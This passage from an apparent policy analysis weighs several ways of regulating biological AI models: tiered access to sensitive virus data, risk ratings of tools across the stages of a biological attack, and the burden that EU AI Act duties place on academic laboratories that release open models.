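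The proposals for "Data Access Levels", which she attributes to many prominent researchers, would sort data by sensitivity. Most data would stay open to everyone, more sensitive data would require proof of identity, and the most sensitive would be open only to accredited users. GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus data, is a partial precedent because it checks who its users are.

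Unlike a compute threshold, data controls depend on what the data contain. A developer would need special permission to train even a small model on restricted virus data, but not to train a huge model on yeast proteins. Developers would also know before training whether the rules applied, because they would have to request the data first.

Verification becomes harder once the data leave the repository. The repository has a record of who received a dataset, but an official cannot tell from outside which data a laboratory used to train its model. Compute is easier to check because a cloud company at least sees how many chips a customer rents. One remedy is to keep the data on secure government computers and let researchers bring their models there. The Action Plan supports such computers for restricted federal data, although not specifically to control biological models.

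The controls also come too late for data that are already public. Hopkins concentrates on new datasets because automated laboratories and computational methods may make it possible to generate large amounts of risky data quickly. She also raises the issue in relation to the plan's idea of sequencing the genomes of all kinds of life on federal land. The data could speed up the search for new medicines, but an open database would be available to foreign governments that keep their own data closed. She wants the program to consider leaving out potential pandemic pathogens or securing the data on them.

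### Risk ratings for individual tools

A rating scheme would assess each tool by which stages of a biological attack it could make easier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has developed methods for this, and Qureshi and colleagues applied the approach to ESM3. They divided an attack into seven stages, starting with forming the intention and ending with release, and judged that the model might help with four of them.

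Small improvements at several stages can add up. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the seven stages, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of completing all of them is

0.5^7 = 0.8%.

If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four stages, the total becomes

0.6^4 × 0.5^3 = 1.6%.

The tool has doubled the overall risk without making any one stage easy, which is the best argument for rating a tool across the whole chain. Critics of such claims, including Peppin and colleagues in 2025, think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk and note that few good models of that risk exist.

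The same arithmetic shows the weakness of ratings. If the true figure at those four stages is 52% instead of 60%, the tool raises the total by only about 17%, and no rater can reliably tell the two figures apart. Qureshi and colleagues used broad categories such as "realistic possibility" to avoid a false impression of precision. They acknowledge that their judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on measurements. The chain also reduces large practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, to a single step.

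A rating may be a sensible way for CAISI to choose which models to test, but it would make a poor legal trigger unless an official body issued it. A developer could not calculate the rating alone, and two careful raters might disagree. The body would also have to revise the rating whenever the tool changed.

### The burden on academic laboratories

Academic and non-profit groups build many biological AI models, and several lawmakers have tried to exempt such groups from AI regulation. New York exempts its universities. The European Commission first proposed a different compute figure for general-purpose models, based partly on models trained with less than 10^23 operations. It then decided these models did not represent what the EU AI Act should cover, because universities and non-profits had trained them only for research.

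The objection to wider coverage is that it could hold back useful biology. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties under the European system, and that the Act's research exemption protects academic work. She also acknowledges in her guide that smaller research groups already suffer most from shortages of data and computing, which access controls on data would make worse.

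Her reply works for a laboratory that keeps its model for its own research, but less well for public releases, which are common in biology. The Act stops exempting research models once their developers place them on the market, which the Commission says can include offering them for download. A separate exemption covers models that developers make solely for science, but a model that anyone can download may also attract commercial users.

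Both readings of the exemption create a problem for Hopkins's position. If it covers open scientific models, it exempts many of the models that worry her most, since she considers open release a reason for concern and gives Evo 2 as an example. If it does not cover them, academics could face the burden she says they will avoid.

Laboratories that adapt someone else's model are less likely to be covered, because the Commission treats them as developers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Evo 2, if the rules applied to it, that would be about 7 × 10^23 operations, or roughly $900,000 of computing at the earlier price. Few academic projects would use nearly that much. The rule also would not cover a small amount of further training on sensitive data, however much it changed what the model could do.

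Keeping a model open under the strictest tier is harder than completing the paperwork. Developers of open models with systemic risk are not exempt from the tier's duties, and Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical way to reduce the risk. A laboratory whose purpose is to let other scientists inspect and build on its model might therefore have to give up the release. A developer could try to compromise by leaving out the most dangerous data and publishing the rest, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2, but none of the three state laws requires a biological developer to make or disclose that choice.
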